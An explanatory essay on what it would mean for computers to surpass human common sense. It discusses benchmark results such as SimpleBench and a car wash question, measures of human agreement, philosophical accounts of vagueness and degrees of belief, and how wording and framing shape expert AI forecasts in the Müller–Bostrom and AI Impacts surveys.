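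OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 41.7% on SimpleBench. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%, and by mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 81.9%. The human baseline is 83.7%, so models closed about 96% of the gap between o1-preview and people in less than two years.

The remaining gap is 1.8 points, or about four questions. Only nine people took the test for the baseline. If one had scored 20 points lower, the human average would have dropped by 2.2 points, putting Claude Fable ahead. SimpleBench still reports that people outperform every model, which is true of these two averages but is very weak evidence about people in general.

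A single question attracted more attention in early 2026. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to 53 models and made each of them choose. A forum post about the results, felix089's *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, reports that 42 models chose walking on the first attempt. Of the 11 that chose driving, only five did so every time in ten further attempts. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

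The models' reasons are revealing. One model, which  quotes

 in *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it means*, advised walking because starting the car and finding a spot would take longer. That is good advice for almost any other errand of 50 metres. The model had matched the question to a common type and missed the one detail that made it different, much as a robot waiter might treat the glass with the cockroach like any other glass.

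Wunderlich writes that any human instinctively knows the answer, but in a control group of 10,000 people given the same forced choice, only 71.5% said "drive". Some of the others may have clicked without reading, a possibility that test designers tend to forget. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) describes a similar case. Earlier researchers had reported that language models lag behind people in understanding simple statements, but a re-examination showed that they had overestimated the people and underestimated the models. People and models both had the most trouble with questions that invite a reasonable but unstated inference.

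The older tests, including HellaSwag, are saturated or close to it, and SimpleBench is nearly at its human baseline. Codesota's guide lists spatial reasoning, the order of events and physical intuition as areas where questions written to trip models up still work. In the car wash results, the same model could get the same question right and then wrong, though those results describe the models of early 2026.

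### How far people agree about what is obvious

All these tests have an answer key, so somebody had to decide what the common-sense answer was. The usual definition of common sense, as what all sensible people know, doesn't help with this. The Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania points out in *How “Common” is Common Sense?* that the definition is circular, because we call people sensible when they have common sense.

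Two members of the laboratory measured agreement instead. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, collected 4,407 claims that somebody had treated as obvious, and had 2,046 people rate 50 each. For every claim, people answered whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most others would. If p is the share who agree, the claim's consensus is

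c = 2 × |p − ½|

which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Its awareness, a, is the share who correctly predict the majority's view. The claim's "commonsensicality" is √(c × a), which is high only if both parts are high.

For example, 19 of 22 raters agreed with the claim that experience is imperative to run a country, so p is 0.86 and c is 0.73. All but one predicted that most people would agree, so a is 0.95, and the claim scores 0.83. Consensus was much lower for the saying that eighty per cent of success is showing up. Only 12 of 21 people agreed with it, so c is 0.14.

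Whiting and Watts then measured how many beliefs are shared by groups of different sizes. According to Liu's (2024) slides on *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, only about 8% of people held the same views on a quarter of the claims, and almost no group shared half of them. These figures are based on 50 selected claims, with a statistical model filling in answers that people never gave, and they probably overstate the agreement. In Knowledge at Wharton, Whiting says that age, education and political leaning did not significantly affect a person's score, but skill at reading other people did.

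Nearly a third of the claims were aphorisms or came from political campaign emails, and people can reasonably differ about those, so the results don't show that people disagree about whether dropped glasses break. People agreed more about plain facts, which *Common sense may depend on one's point of view* (2024) illustrates with the number of sides of a triangle. But facts scored only about nine points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale, so the disagreement isn't limited to aphorisms and campaign emails.

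In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) gave the same claims to 35 language models and scored them the same way as people. A model earned credit for agreeing with the human majority and for predicting what the majority thought. Twenty-five models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than about a third.

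Some of these results are strange. Flan-T5-XXL, a small and fairly old model, did about as well as GPT-4, and there was no significant relation between a model's score and how much users liked its answers. Perhaps the more capable models' answers really do differ from ordinary opinion. But the scoring also penalizes minority opinions, even when people are almost evenly split. Claude 3 Opus lost credit for disagreeing that eighty per cent of success is showing up, although nine of the 21 raters also disagreed. If two more had disagreed, the same answer would have earned credit. The raters were also all English speakers living in the United States, and a different population might have produced a different ranking.

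Nguyen and colleagues criticize answer keys more generally. Audits of common-sense benchmarks have found that up to a quarter of the official answers change when new people label the questions. A score of 98% on such a test mostly shows that a model agrees with the people who wrote it.

### What "human" and "surpass" could mean

Whether a model surpasses people on the car wash question depends on which human standard is used. The average person gets it right 71.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the same people gets it right every time, as does the best individual. GPT-5, with seven correct answers in ten, is about level with the average person and worse than the vote. The five models that never failed beat the average person but only tie with the vote.

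On SimpleBench, Claude Fable scores just below the average of nine people. SimpleBench's makers said in 2024 that people can score over 90%, so a machine would have further to go to beat the best of them. Whiting and Watts's measure treats the majority's opinion as the correct answer, so a machine cannot surpass the consensus. It can only agree with the majority more reliably than most people do, as Mixtral-8x22B does to a modest degree. A model that agreed every time would outscore nearly everyone, but its answers would be no better than the majority's.

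That last case is odd if common sense means sound judgement. If most people believe something false about how to treat a burn, for example, a sensible adviser should contradict them, but would lose credit for doing so. Anyone who wants machines to surpass human judgement presumably hopes they will sometimes disagree with us. None of these tests measures that kind of disagreement, or puts a machine in charge of anything to see what it decides.

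Surpassing human common sense could also mean either doing better on average or doing better in every case. A robot waiter that makes one serious mistake in 10,000 drinks, where human waiters make five, has surpassed them on average. But if its one mistake is to serve the cockroach, which no human waiter would do, many guests will say that it has no common sense at all. Kocijan and colleagues have this kind of reliability in mind when they say that self-driving cars need near-perfect performance. But a rule that a machine must never fail where a person would succeed is extremely strict. People don't meet it when we compare them with each other, since more than a quarter of them would have walked to the car wash.

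### Does passing a test only show that the test was poor?

Machines have passed one common-sense test after another, and each time somebody has concluded that the test was bad. The Winograd challenge is the best evidence that the tests were flawed. Its creators said that passing it would show common sense, but after systems passed, they concluded that it did not. Hofstadter gave his warning eight years before systems passed, so it was not an excuse made up afterwards.

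A test samples a few abilities, and we infer the rest from what we know about the people who take it. Somebody who can pass a law exam can usually do other things a lawyer does. A University of Sydney (2026) article argues that this inference fails for AI, so a high score measures only performance on the test. For example, a model can discuss car washes at length and still fail a question about whether to walk to one, which a person who knew that cars go to car washes would presumably never get wrong.

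Taken literally, though, the claim can't be disproved. If every pass proves that the test was poor, no result could count as evidence of common sense, and a forecast that machines will surpass people at it could never come true. Judging by the car wash figures, people who argue this way also tend to hold machines to a standard they don't apply to humans.

A fairer way to check is to see whether models that pass old tests also do well on new ones. If their success came only from tricks specific to each test, they should score poorly on every new test. Early SimpleBench entrants roughly fit this pattern, scoring under 50% when HellaSwag scores were already close to the ceiling. But later models came within two points of the human baseline on questions that SimpleBench's makers have kept private. Developers may have trained them on similar trick questions, so some of the gain could still be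 narrow, though it is hard to believe that all of it is. Kocijan and colleagues themselves thought it likely that language models that solve the existing Winograd schemas would also solve schemas on subjects the collection leaves out.

So the word "only" is too strong. Passing the Winograd challenge was weak evidence of common sense, and passing several differently built tests is better evidence, though neither shows how a machine would handle a physical situation, such as holding a cracked glass. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any set of short questions of one kind can be enough. They suggest longer tasks, such as answering open questions about a whole document or carrying out a new job from spoken instructions. These would be harder to pass by tricks, but also harder to mark, because without an answer key somebody would have to judge whether the machine had been sensible.

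## What one percentage can mean when the event is vague

A common-sense test has an answer key, however imperfect. A researcher who has to say how likely computers are to surpass human common sense by 2040 has nothing of the kind, and must decide what would count before estimating anything. Suppose an imaginary researcher, Ada, can think of three things the question might mean and has a forecast for each:

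| What "surpass human common sense" might mean | Ada's probability by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Beating the average person on written common-sense tests | 99% |
| Handling unfamiliar everyday situations more reliably than the average adult | 85% |
| Judging practical matters better than the most sensible people do | 30% |

Ada doesn't know which of these the questioner has in mind. She gives the readings weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and averages:

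0.3 × 99% + 0.4 × 85% + 0.3 × 30% ≈ 73%

Her colleague Ben agrees with all three forecasts but thinks common sense is mostly good judgement. His weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so his answer is 48%. The 25-point gap between their answers comes entirely from their different views of what common sense is.

In general, the answer is P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … , where each p is the probability under one reading, each w is the weight of that reading, and the weights add up to 1. P lies between the lowest and highest p, so here it could be anything from 30% to 99%, depending only on the weights.

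Researchers can also give the same answer but have different forecasts. A third researcher might answer 60% because they think the chance is 60% under every reading. A fourth might give the readings chances of 100%, 60% and 20%, weight them equally, and also answer 60%, the average.

The weights express different kinds of opinion. Ada's are a guess about what the questioner meant, and the questioner could correct her. Ben's reflect what he thinks the term ought to mean, so they are closer to a choice than a forecast. Somebody else might base the weights on a prediction of how people will use the term in 2040. If a survey records only the final percentage, readers can't separate these opinions about the term from beliefs about machines.

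Many respondents probably answer for the first reading that comes to mind instead of averaging across readings. Suppose ten people share Ada's forecasts and each picks one reading. If three pick the first reading in the table, four the second and three the third, the median answer is 85%. If one picks the first, two the second and seven the third, the median is 30%, which is 55 points lower even though their forecasts about AI haven't changed.

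### A question for a clairvoyant

Ronald Howard, who in 1964 coined the term "decision analysis" for the systematic study of decisions under uncertainty, had a test for questions like this. A question is clear if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. The clairvoyant knows every fact about the future, including every measurement anybody will take and every document anybody will write, but won't make judgement calls. Analysts call this the clairvoyance test or, as in SDG's *The Clarity Test*, the clarity test.

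Even a clairvoyant who knew every answer that any computer will give before 2041 couldn't say whether computers will have surpassed human common sense by then. We would first have to decide which people to compare them with, whether being better on average is enough, and whether one machine has to surpass people at every task or a different machine can do so at each task.

The question "Will a model score above 83.7% on SimpleBench by the end of 2027?" comes much closer to passing the clairvoyant test, though the clairvoyant might still ask whether a model may take SimpleBench several times and keep its best score. People who write questions usually stop refining them when the remaining doubts seem unlikely to affect the answer.

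A clear question may still be impossible to check. For example, "Will an even number of people lose their keys on 1 May 2040?" is clear enough once somebody has defined losing keys, but nobody will ever count those people. If a question names a panel to settle it, respondents are forecasting the panel's verdict.

### Ambiguous, incomplete or vague

*A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which is about determinate facts, from linguistic uncertainty, which comes from the words. The clairvoyant removes the epistemic uncertainty, so anything that still prevents an answer is linguistic. The paper was written for ecologists, who have to decide such things as whether a species is "endangered", but its distinctions apply just as well to questions about machines.

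A term is ambiguous if it has several meanings and it isn't clear which one the speaker intends. "Common sense", for instance, can mean everyday knowledge or sound judgement, and the questioner can fix this by saying which. A statement is underspecified if it is more general than the reader needs. Whichever meaning is chosen, "Computers will surpass human common sense" is underspecified because it has no date. Adding "by 2040" supplies one.

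Vagueness is harder to get rid of. A term is vague if it has borderline cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mother wants to know whether her son is obese. She calculates his body mass index, where a score above 30 means obese, and then tries a weight-for-height chart, but neither accounts for every relevant factor, such as the ratio of fat to muscle. If no possible method of inquiry could settle whether he is obese, he is an absolute borderline case, and we begin to suspect that the problem is the concept of obesity.

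Suppose experts are asked whether a machine will surpass human common sense by 2040, and are told that "common sense" means handling everyday situations. By then a machine might do better than a typical adult in kitchens and offices, about equally well on building sites, and worse with toddlers. Everybody could agree on that and still not know whether to say that it had surpassed human common sense. The questioner could require it to do better in 75% of situations, or in 95%, but the ordinary meaning of the term doesn't favour either number.

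### Müller and Bostrom's definition in use

Müller and Bostrom knew about these problems when they asked about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Even so, "most" and "typical human" were open to interpretation. In 2012 and 2013 they invited about 550 people from four groups. Each person named the years by which they gave such machines a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. These are the median answers:

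| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
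| All | 170 of about 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The best-known result is the even chance by 2040. It depends heavily on the people at the general-intelligence conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies and are committed to general AI as the field's goal. The medians of the other groups were eight to ten years later. The published median for a 90% chance, 2075, is also slightly too early because it leaves out 28 people who said the probability would never reach 90%. Counting their answers as later than any year would make the median later.

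Müller and Bostrom noticed that many more of the respondents' comments were about the difficulty of asking good questions than about the difficulty of predicting. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* reproduces the comments. In several, respondents in effect ask which reading of the question to answer. One anonymous respondent asked whether a program designed for a single profession would count, and thought that if so, machines might already have reached the target. "Most" professions is easier to achieve if "scientist" counts as one profession than if it is split into hundreds, such as "nuclear fission researcher".

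J. Mark Bishop drew the opposite conclusion from the same definition and felt forced to answer "never". He could imagine machines matching people in several narrow professions, but thought that doing most professions at once would take an overall understanding that no program could have. Caspar Bowden asked whether the definition required a robot body, since a program might make an adequate accountant or lawyer but obviously not a tennis player. Rolf Pfeifer pointed out that people keep inventing professions, so the list would be completely different by the time such machines existed, if they ever did.

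Under one reading, therefore, the event happened before 2013, and under another it never happens, which is the widest range the questionnaire allowed. A respondent between these extremes might have given a collection of specialised programs a 90% chance by 2040 and a single general system a 40% chance. If that person had weighted the first reading at 0.4 and the second at 0.6, they would have reported 60%, which matches neither forecast.

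Another pair of answers suggests that people read the questionnaire loosely. Nearly 18% of respondents ticked a box stating that no method would ever contribute to the aim, but only 4% said the probability would never reach 50%. Most of those who ticked the box must therefore have named a year by which they thought such machines had a 50% chance of existing, unless they left the question about dates blank.

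Some people objected to the whole questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer because the questions seemed biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that others like him had stayed away, so they pressed 28 people who hadn't replied. Only three then answered, and their dates weren't especially late, but Müller and Bostrom admit that the sample is too small to prove much. They say they aimed to measure opinion, not to obtain well-founded predictions. Their figures do show that many of these experts took the prospect seriously, since most of the interpretations people complained about are demanding. But the 2040 date is much weaker as a forecast of any particular event.

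### Believing something to a degree when it is borderline

The mixture formula is easiest to understand when a term is ambiguous, because there is a fact about which meaning the questioner intended. The weights are harder to interpret when a term is vague. If the clairvoyant told us exactly what machines will be able to do in 2040, and those machines were a borderline case, somebody might still believe "to about 60%" that they surpass human common sense. Philosophers disagree about what that number could mean.

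Epistemicism is the view that every vague word has a sharp boundary, though we can't find out where it is. If so, there is an exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, and an exact level of performance at which a machine surpasses human common sense. The 60% is then an ordinary credence that the machines have crossed that boundary, and the weights in the formula are credences about where it lies.

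The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thinks that vagueness produces its own kind of partial belief. Believing something with less than full conviction is very common and, as Wright (2006) remarks, usually has nothing to do with vagueness. Someone guessing how a coin has landed, for example, is uncertain. But a man with thinning hair is a borderline case, and Schiffer thinks that someone looking at him is ambivalent, drawn towards both "bald" and "not bald" without supposing that one of them is definitely right.

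The two attitudes seem to follow different rules. MacFarlane gives an example in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*. If two fair coins are about to be tossed, the chance that the first lands heads and the second tails is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose that the first coin is borderline shiny, the second is borderline old, and you half-believe each description. By the rules of probability, you should believe to degree 0.25 that the first is shiny and the second is old, but MacFarlane sees nothing irrational in half-believing the whole claim. Schiffer's rule, which takes the lower of the two degrees of belief, gives 0.5.

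The difference matters if a survey defines common sense as a list of abilities. Suppose the list has ten unrelated abilities, such as tact and packing a suitcase. Machines are borderline at each, and a respondent half-believes that machines surpass people at each. By the rules of probability, the respondent should give less than a 0.1% chance that machines surpass people at all ten. Under Schiffer's rule, the answer is still 50%.

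Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, starts from the idea that truth comes in degrees. According to Williams's summary (*Nicholas JJ Smith*, 2011), "bald" is vague because if two men have very similar hair, the claims that each is bald are very close in how true they are. One more correct answer on a test therefore couldn't turn "this machine surpasses human common sense" from plainly false into plainly true. Smith defines a degree of belief as an expected truth value. To calculate it, you multiply the probability of each possible outcome by how true the statement would be in that outcome, then add up the results.

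MacFarlane has another example that makes it possible to compare all three views. John doesn't know how many hairs Frank has:

| Frank's hairs | John's probability | How far John would accept "Frank is bald" if he knew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 18 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 37 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 0 |

Multiplying across and adding up gives 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.59, which a survey might record as 60%. For an epistemicist, the last column holds John's credences that each number of hairs falls within the hidden boundary, so there is a 59% chance that Frank is bald. If the column holds degrees of truth, 0.59 is Smith's expected truth value. Schiffer would keep ordinary and vague beliefs separate. John has ordinary beliefs of 0.20 that Frank is bald and 0.20 that he isn't, plus vague beliefs of 0.39 that he is and 0.21 that he isn't, so about two thirds of the 59% is ambivalence. If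 John counted the hairs and found 37, his belief that Frank is bald would be 50% and would stay there.

An expert's 60% for machines could reflect uncertainty about what they will be able to do, the vagueness of the term "common sense", or both. Surveys could help separate these by asking respondents what they would say if they knew everything that machines would be able to do in 2040. Respondents who expect to give a firm yes or no are uncertain about the future, while for those who expect to still say 60%, the number reflects the vagueness of the term.

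Schiffer's and Smith's accounts both have serious problems. MacFarlane adapts a case from the philosopher Rosanna Keefe in which Tek and Tim are both borderline tall, but Tek is taller. You believe to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. Schiffer's rules then assign 0.4 to "both are tall" and also to "Tim is tall and Tek isn't", which is absurd because Tek is taller than Tim. MacFarlane also shows that combining Schiffer's rules for the two kinds of belief can produce degrees that add up to 0.97 when they should add up to 1. He still finds the basic distinction compelling.

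Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, objects that Smith's formula does not allow for personal judgement about borderline cases. Suppose Bob calls people tall slightly more readily than Cam does. When both know Tek's exact height, Bob should believe more strongly than Cam that Tek is tall, but the formula gives both the same number, the actual degree of truth. It would also give Ada and Ben the same answer about common sense, since their forecasts of what machines will do are identical. To allow for the difference, the formula would have to use each person's own opinion of how true the statement would be. Keefe doubts that any neat numerical account will work for vague beliefs, and that seems the safest conclusion for surveys.

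Smith insists on a single number because people can act in only one way at a time. Someone facing a dangerous dog, for instance, cannot both back away slowly and run. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision*, a reply to Smith, describes two rational people who have the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief but decide differently. For example, officials in one town might be sure that machines will handle about half of its advice work, while officials in another think it equally likely that machines will handle all of it or none. Both groups might say "50%" when asked whether machines will take over the work. Retraining half the advisers makes sense in the first town, but in the second it is certain to be too many or too few.

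### What "could" adds

Even a precise definition of common sense would leave the word "could" in the invented sentence. An imaginary researcher might hold all these beliefs about a machine that surpasses human common sense:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such a machine is possible in principle, because no law of nature rules it out | 98% |
| At some point people will know how to build one | 85% |
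| Somebody will build one | 75% |
| Somebody will build one by 2040 | 45% |

Each claim implies the ones above it, so the probabilities can't increase from top to bottom. They can fall a lot, though, and a newspaper could report any of them as the chance that computers "could" surpass human common sense. Sometimes "could" adds nothing to the meaning; for example, most people take "a 60% chance that it could rain" to mean a 60% chance of rain.

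The 98% isn't really a forecast. Either the laws of nature allow such a machine or they don't, and nothing that happens before 2040 will change that. The researcher's 2% of doubt concerns physics and the nature of minds. A claim with a date also depends on money, laws and what people want:

P(built by 2040) = P(feasible by 2040) × P(built by 2040, if feasible by 2040)

If the probabilities on the right are 60% and 70%, the machine has a 42% chance of existing by 2040.

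Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist who commented on Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, had doubts of this second kind. He wrote that computers were already superhuman in many respects, but that it wasn't clear who would pay for machines with broad abilities to act on their own. Someone with this view could be confident that such a machine is feasible and still doubt that anybody will build one. Müller and Bostrom asked when the machines would "exist", so this doubt should have led to a later answer. In its question about full automation of labour, AI Impacts asked only when machines could be built to do every job, so the same doubt shouldn't affect the answer.

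"Could be built" is also hard for the clairvoyant to judge. If nobody builds the machine, a complete record of what happens won't directly show whether somebody could have. The clairvoyant would also need to know what would have happened if people had tried, and a survey organiser won't know that.

Answers to such questions can differ widely, as they did in an older poll that Müller and Bostrom partly published. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Fifty of them, or 41%, chose "never". The same day, 110 people voted on when we would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and 14% chose "never". Some may have believed that people would have the knowledge but never build the machine, and others may have thought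 that "every aspect" demanded more than "human thought", but we can't tell from the votes.

### Conditions

Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The answers are therefore conditional probabilities. To get from one to a plain forecast, a reader also needs the chance that the condition holds, and the probability of the event if it doesn't. Suppose somebody gives the machines a 60% chance by 2040 without a disruption and 10% with one, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a disruption. The unconditional forecast is

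0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

The condition is vague. A world war would presumably count as a major negative disruption, but it is less clear whether a deep recession or a legal ban on large AI systems would. In an earlier survey, from 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom asked people to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress". This condition excludes less, because a war could badly disrupt science for ten years without halting it. The median year for an even chance was 2050 in that survey and 2040 in the later one. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the condition, because the respondents and the milestone also changed.

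People often leave out the conditions when they summarise results. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that their milestone would be reached at some point, and then to estimate the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of it, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. If a respondent gave the milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2040 and answered 75% to the thirty-year question, those answers together imply only about a 38% chance that the milestone is reached by 2040 and such superintelligence follows within thirty years.

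On the same assumption, respondents also divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average they gave 31% to the two bad outcomes together. The figure was 35% or 36% at the conferences and about 20% among the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom's summary presents the 31% as the chance that the move to superintelligence turns out badly, but they had asked about the impact of machines that can do most professions, whether or not superintelligence follows. Tom Ziemke, another respondent, found it odd to make people who didn't believe in such machines assume they would exist, and expected the answers to be very hard to interpret as a result.

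A forecast that is conditional on what people do can mislead in another way. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the example of a steep carbon tax. When asked how much damage climate change will do if governments adopt one, forecasters may assume that governments would act only after Florida was under water. The tax then looks useless, although it might work very well if adopted today. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the policy started immediately, which separates its effect from the chance that anybody adopts it. But no future event can show who was right, because the policy won't start immediately.

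### The price of a precise question

Researchers disagree about how easy it is to remove vagueness by defining every term. Morgan and Henrion, in a 1990 book on uncertainty, wrote that imprecise language is "usually relatively easy to remove with a bit of clear thinking". Fourcultures' *Being Vague about Risk Assessment* reports a reply from Mark Colyvan, one of the researchers behind the ecological taxonomy, that if it were so easy, they wouldn't have needed "usually", "relatively" and "a bit". Colyvan also argues that wherever people use vague terms, they need methods other than probability, which is close to Schiffer's position.

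Colyvan is right that nobody can remove all vagueness, but a survey only needs borderline cases to be rare enough that they hardly affect the answers. "By 2040" doesn't specify a time zone, but it is still much better than "soon".

Müller and Bostrom kept to four questions with simple choices because they wanted many people to reply. A definition precise enough to deal with every comment they received would have filled a page, and busy researchers might have skimmed it or given up.

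The bigger problem is that a precise question may no longer be about what people wanted to know. Karger and colleagues call this the trade-off between rigour and relevance. It is easy to settle whether a model will beat 83.7% on SimpleBench, but nobody knows how to settle the far more important question of whether machines will have better judgement than the people who rely on them. The Winograd schemas seemed for a while to be both rigorous and relevant. They were just as precise after programs had solved them, but by then the schemas' creators doubted that a pass meant much.

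Karger and colleagues recommend asking a cluster of precise questions about indicators that correlate with the vague event but overlap as little as possible with each other. For common sense, these might include a household robot's accident rate, scores on private tests, and whether insurers charge less when a machine makes the decision. A survey can then publish the separate probabilities and let readers weight them. Ada and Ben's forecasts of 99%, 85% and 30% would be more useful to almost anyone than 73% or 48%, because readers could work out a figure that fits their own idea of common sense.

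Somebody still has to choose the indicators. Karger and colleagues propose a measure called the evidence ratio, which compares what forecasters expect if an indicator event happens with what they expect if it doesn't:

evidence ratio = (gap between the two average forecasts) ÷ (average spread among forecasters, plus a small constant)

In one illustration, forecasters consider whether AI will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. If it does, they give a 45% chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045. If it doesn't, they give a 10% chance, a gap of 35 points. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points in one case and 4 in the other, the average is 7, and dividing the gap by that average gives a ratio of 5. The ratio is zero for the question of whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series in 2030, because the result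 wouldn't change anyone's forecast of growth.

This is a sensible way to discard irrelevant questions, but it measures only whether forecasters think an indicator matters. In 2011, a panel as confident in the Winograd test as its creators were would have given it a high ratio. Hofstadter expected clever tricks to beat the test, so including him on the panel would have lowered the ratio a little.

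## How the wording of a question changes the answer

In 2016, AI Impacts replaced Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with a more demanding one, partly because it feared that respondents had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance. The median researcher then gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2057. The medians for similar events in earlier surveys had ranged from 2035 to 2050, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The new definition may explain the later date, but the comparison can't show that it does, because the respondents and the year were also different.

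A better method is to randomly split one set of people into groups and give each group a different version of the question. The groups should hold similar opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the questions. If the versions differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, that difference is a framing effect.

### The AI Impacts questionnaire

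AI Impacts has compared question wordings in its survey since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that each respondent is randomly given either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions throughout, because switching between the two might confuse people. The survey also randomly assigns each respondent to forecast either HLMI or full automation of labour.

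The HLMI question is about unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Respondents answer questions about particular occupations before they reach the one about full automation of labour. They first learn that an occupation is "fully automatable" when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, again whether or not anyone uses them. They forecast when this will be true of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become fully automatable, and forecast when it will. Last, they forecast when labour will be fully automated, meaning that for every occupation "machines could be built to carry out the task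 better and more cheaply" than people do.

AI Impacts had test respondents say aloud, as they took the survey, what they thought each question meant and how they were arriving at an answer. This is a good way to find confusing questions, but it is less likely to reveal influences that people don't notice, such as a number they wrote down a minute earlier.

The dates below are the combined forecasts from three rounds. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, so these dates aren't medians.

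| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

AI Impacts subtitled its report on the 2024 round "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates have moved earlier again.

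### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In a 2023 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047 and at every occupation by 2116. This 69-year gap was smaller than in earlier rounds of the survey, when it was 77 years (2016) and 104 years (2022).

This is very odd, because a job is either a task or a collection of tasks. The definition of full automation of labour even refers to an occupation as "the task". If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which job could be left. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI, and anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should give full automation at least the same chance.

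Different researchers answered the two questions, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves. But they were assigned to the groups at random, so many people in one group would very likely have answered quite differently if asked the other question.

Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but they mistakenly quote Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap would be much less surprising under that definition, because machines might match a typical human at most professions long before they outperformed people at all of them.

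The median answers from 2016 show how large the effect can be. Researchers who were asked directly about every task gave HLMI an even chance within 40 years, while those who first considered particular jobs gave full automation of labour an even chance within 90. Researchers who were asked for probabilities instead of years gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and full automation a 0.01% chance, a thousandfold difference.

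In 2016, the median researcher expected to wait 50 years for an even chance that machines could replace AI researchers. The wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was ten years shorter, even though HLMI covers every task and AI research is only one job.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. An earlier version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), lists several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. If many researchers expect a disruption, they should give later dates for a question without that instruction.

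That can't explain much of the gap. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years if there is no disruption and no chance if there is one. To bring the overall probability down to 0.01%, the researcher would have to think that science had only a 0.1% chance of avoiding disruption:

0.1% × 10% = 0.01%

Hardly anyone can have been 99.9% sure of a disaster on that scale.

Respondents may also have read the two questions differently. Testing the questions led Grace and colleagues to think that some people may include physical work when they imagine automating a job but not when they imagine automating a task. Others may assume, despite instructions not to, that full automation requires employers to adopt the machines.

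AI researchers mostly work at computers, yet respondents expected machines to take longer to replace them than to master every task, so physical work isn't a very convincing explanation for the later forecasts for jobs. When respondents in 2023 named a job that would be among the last to be automated, 91 chose one in computing or mathematics, more than in any other category. Healthcare practitioners and technical staff came up 56 times and managers 49. Respondents may know best what makes their own work difficult, or they may overestimate how difficult it is.

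Another explanation is unpacking, the tendency to judge an event differently once its parts are spelled out. "Every task" is abstract and may make respondents think of a very clever computer, while "surgeon" makes them think of operating on a patient who has started to bleed. Respondents who have searched for the job that will be hardest to automate have thought of many more obstacles than those who have only read the definition of HLMI.

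Anchoring could have a similar effect. An anchor is a number that people have in mind when they start to estimate, which pulls their estimate towards it. In 2016, the median date for the hardest job was 100 years away, so respondents had usually just written down a very distant date before they came to full automation. Their median for full automation was 90 years, which is also inconsistent, because machines can't do all jobs before they can do the hardest one, so the median for all jobs should have been at least as late.

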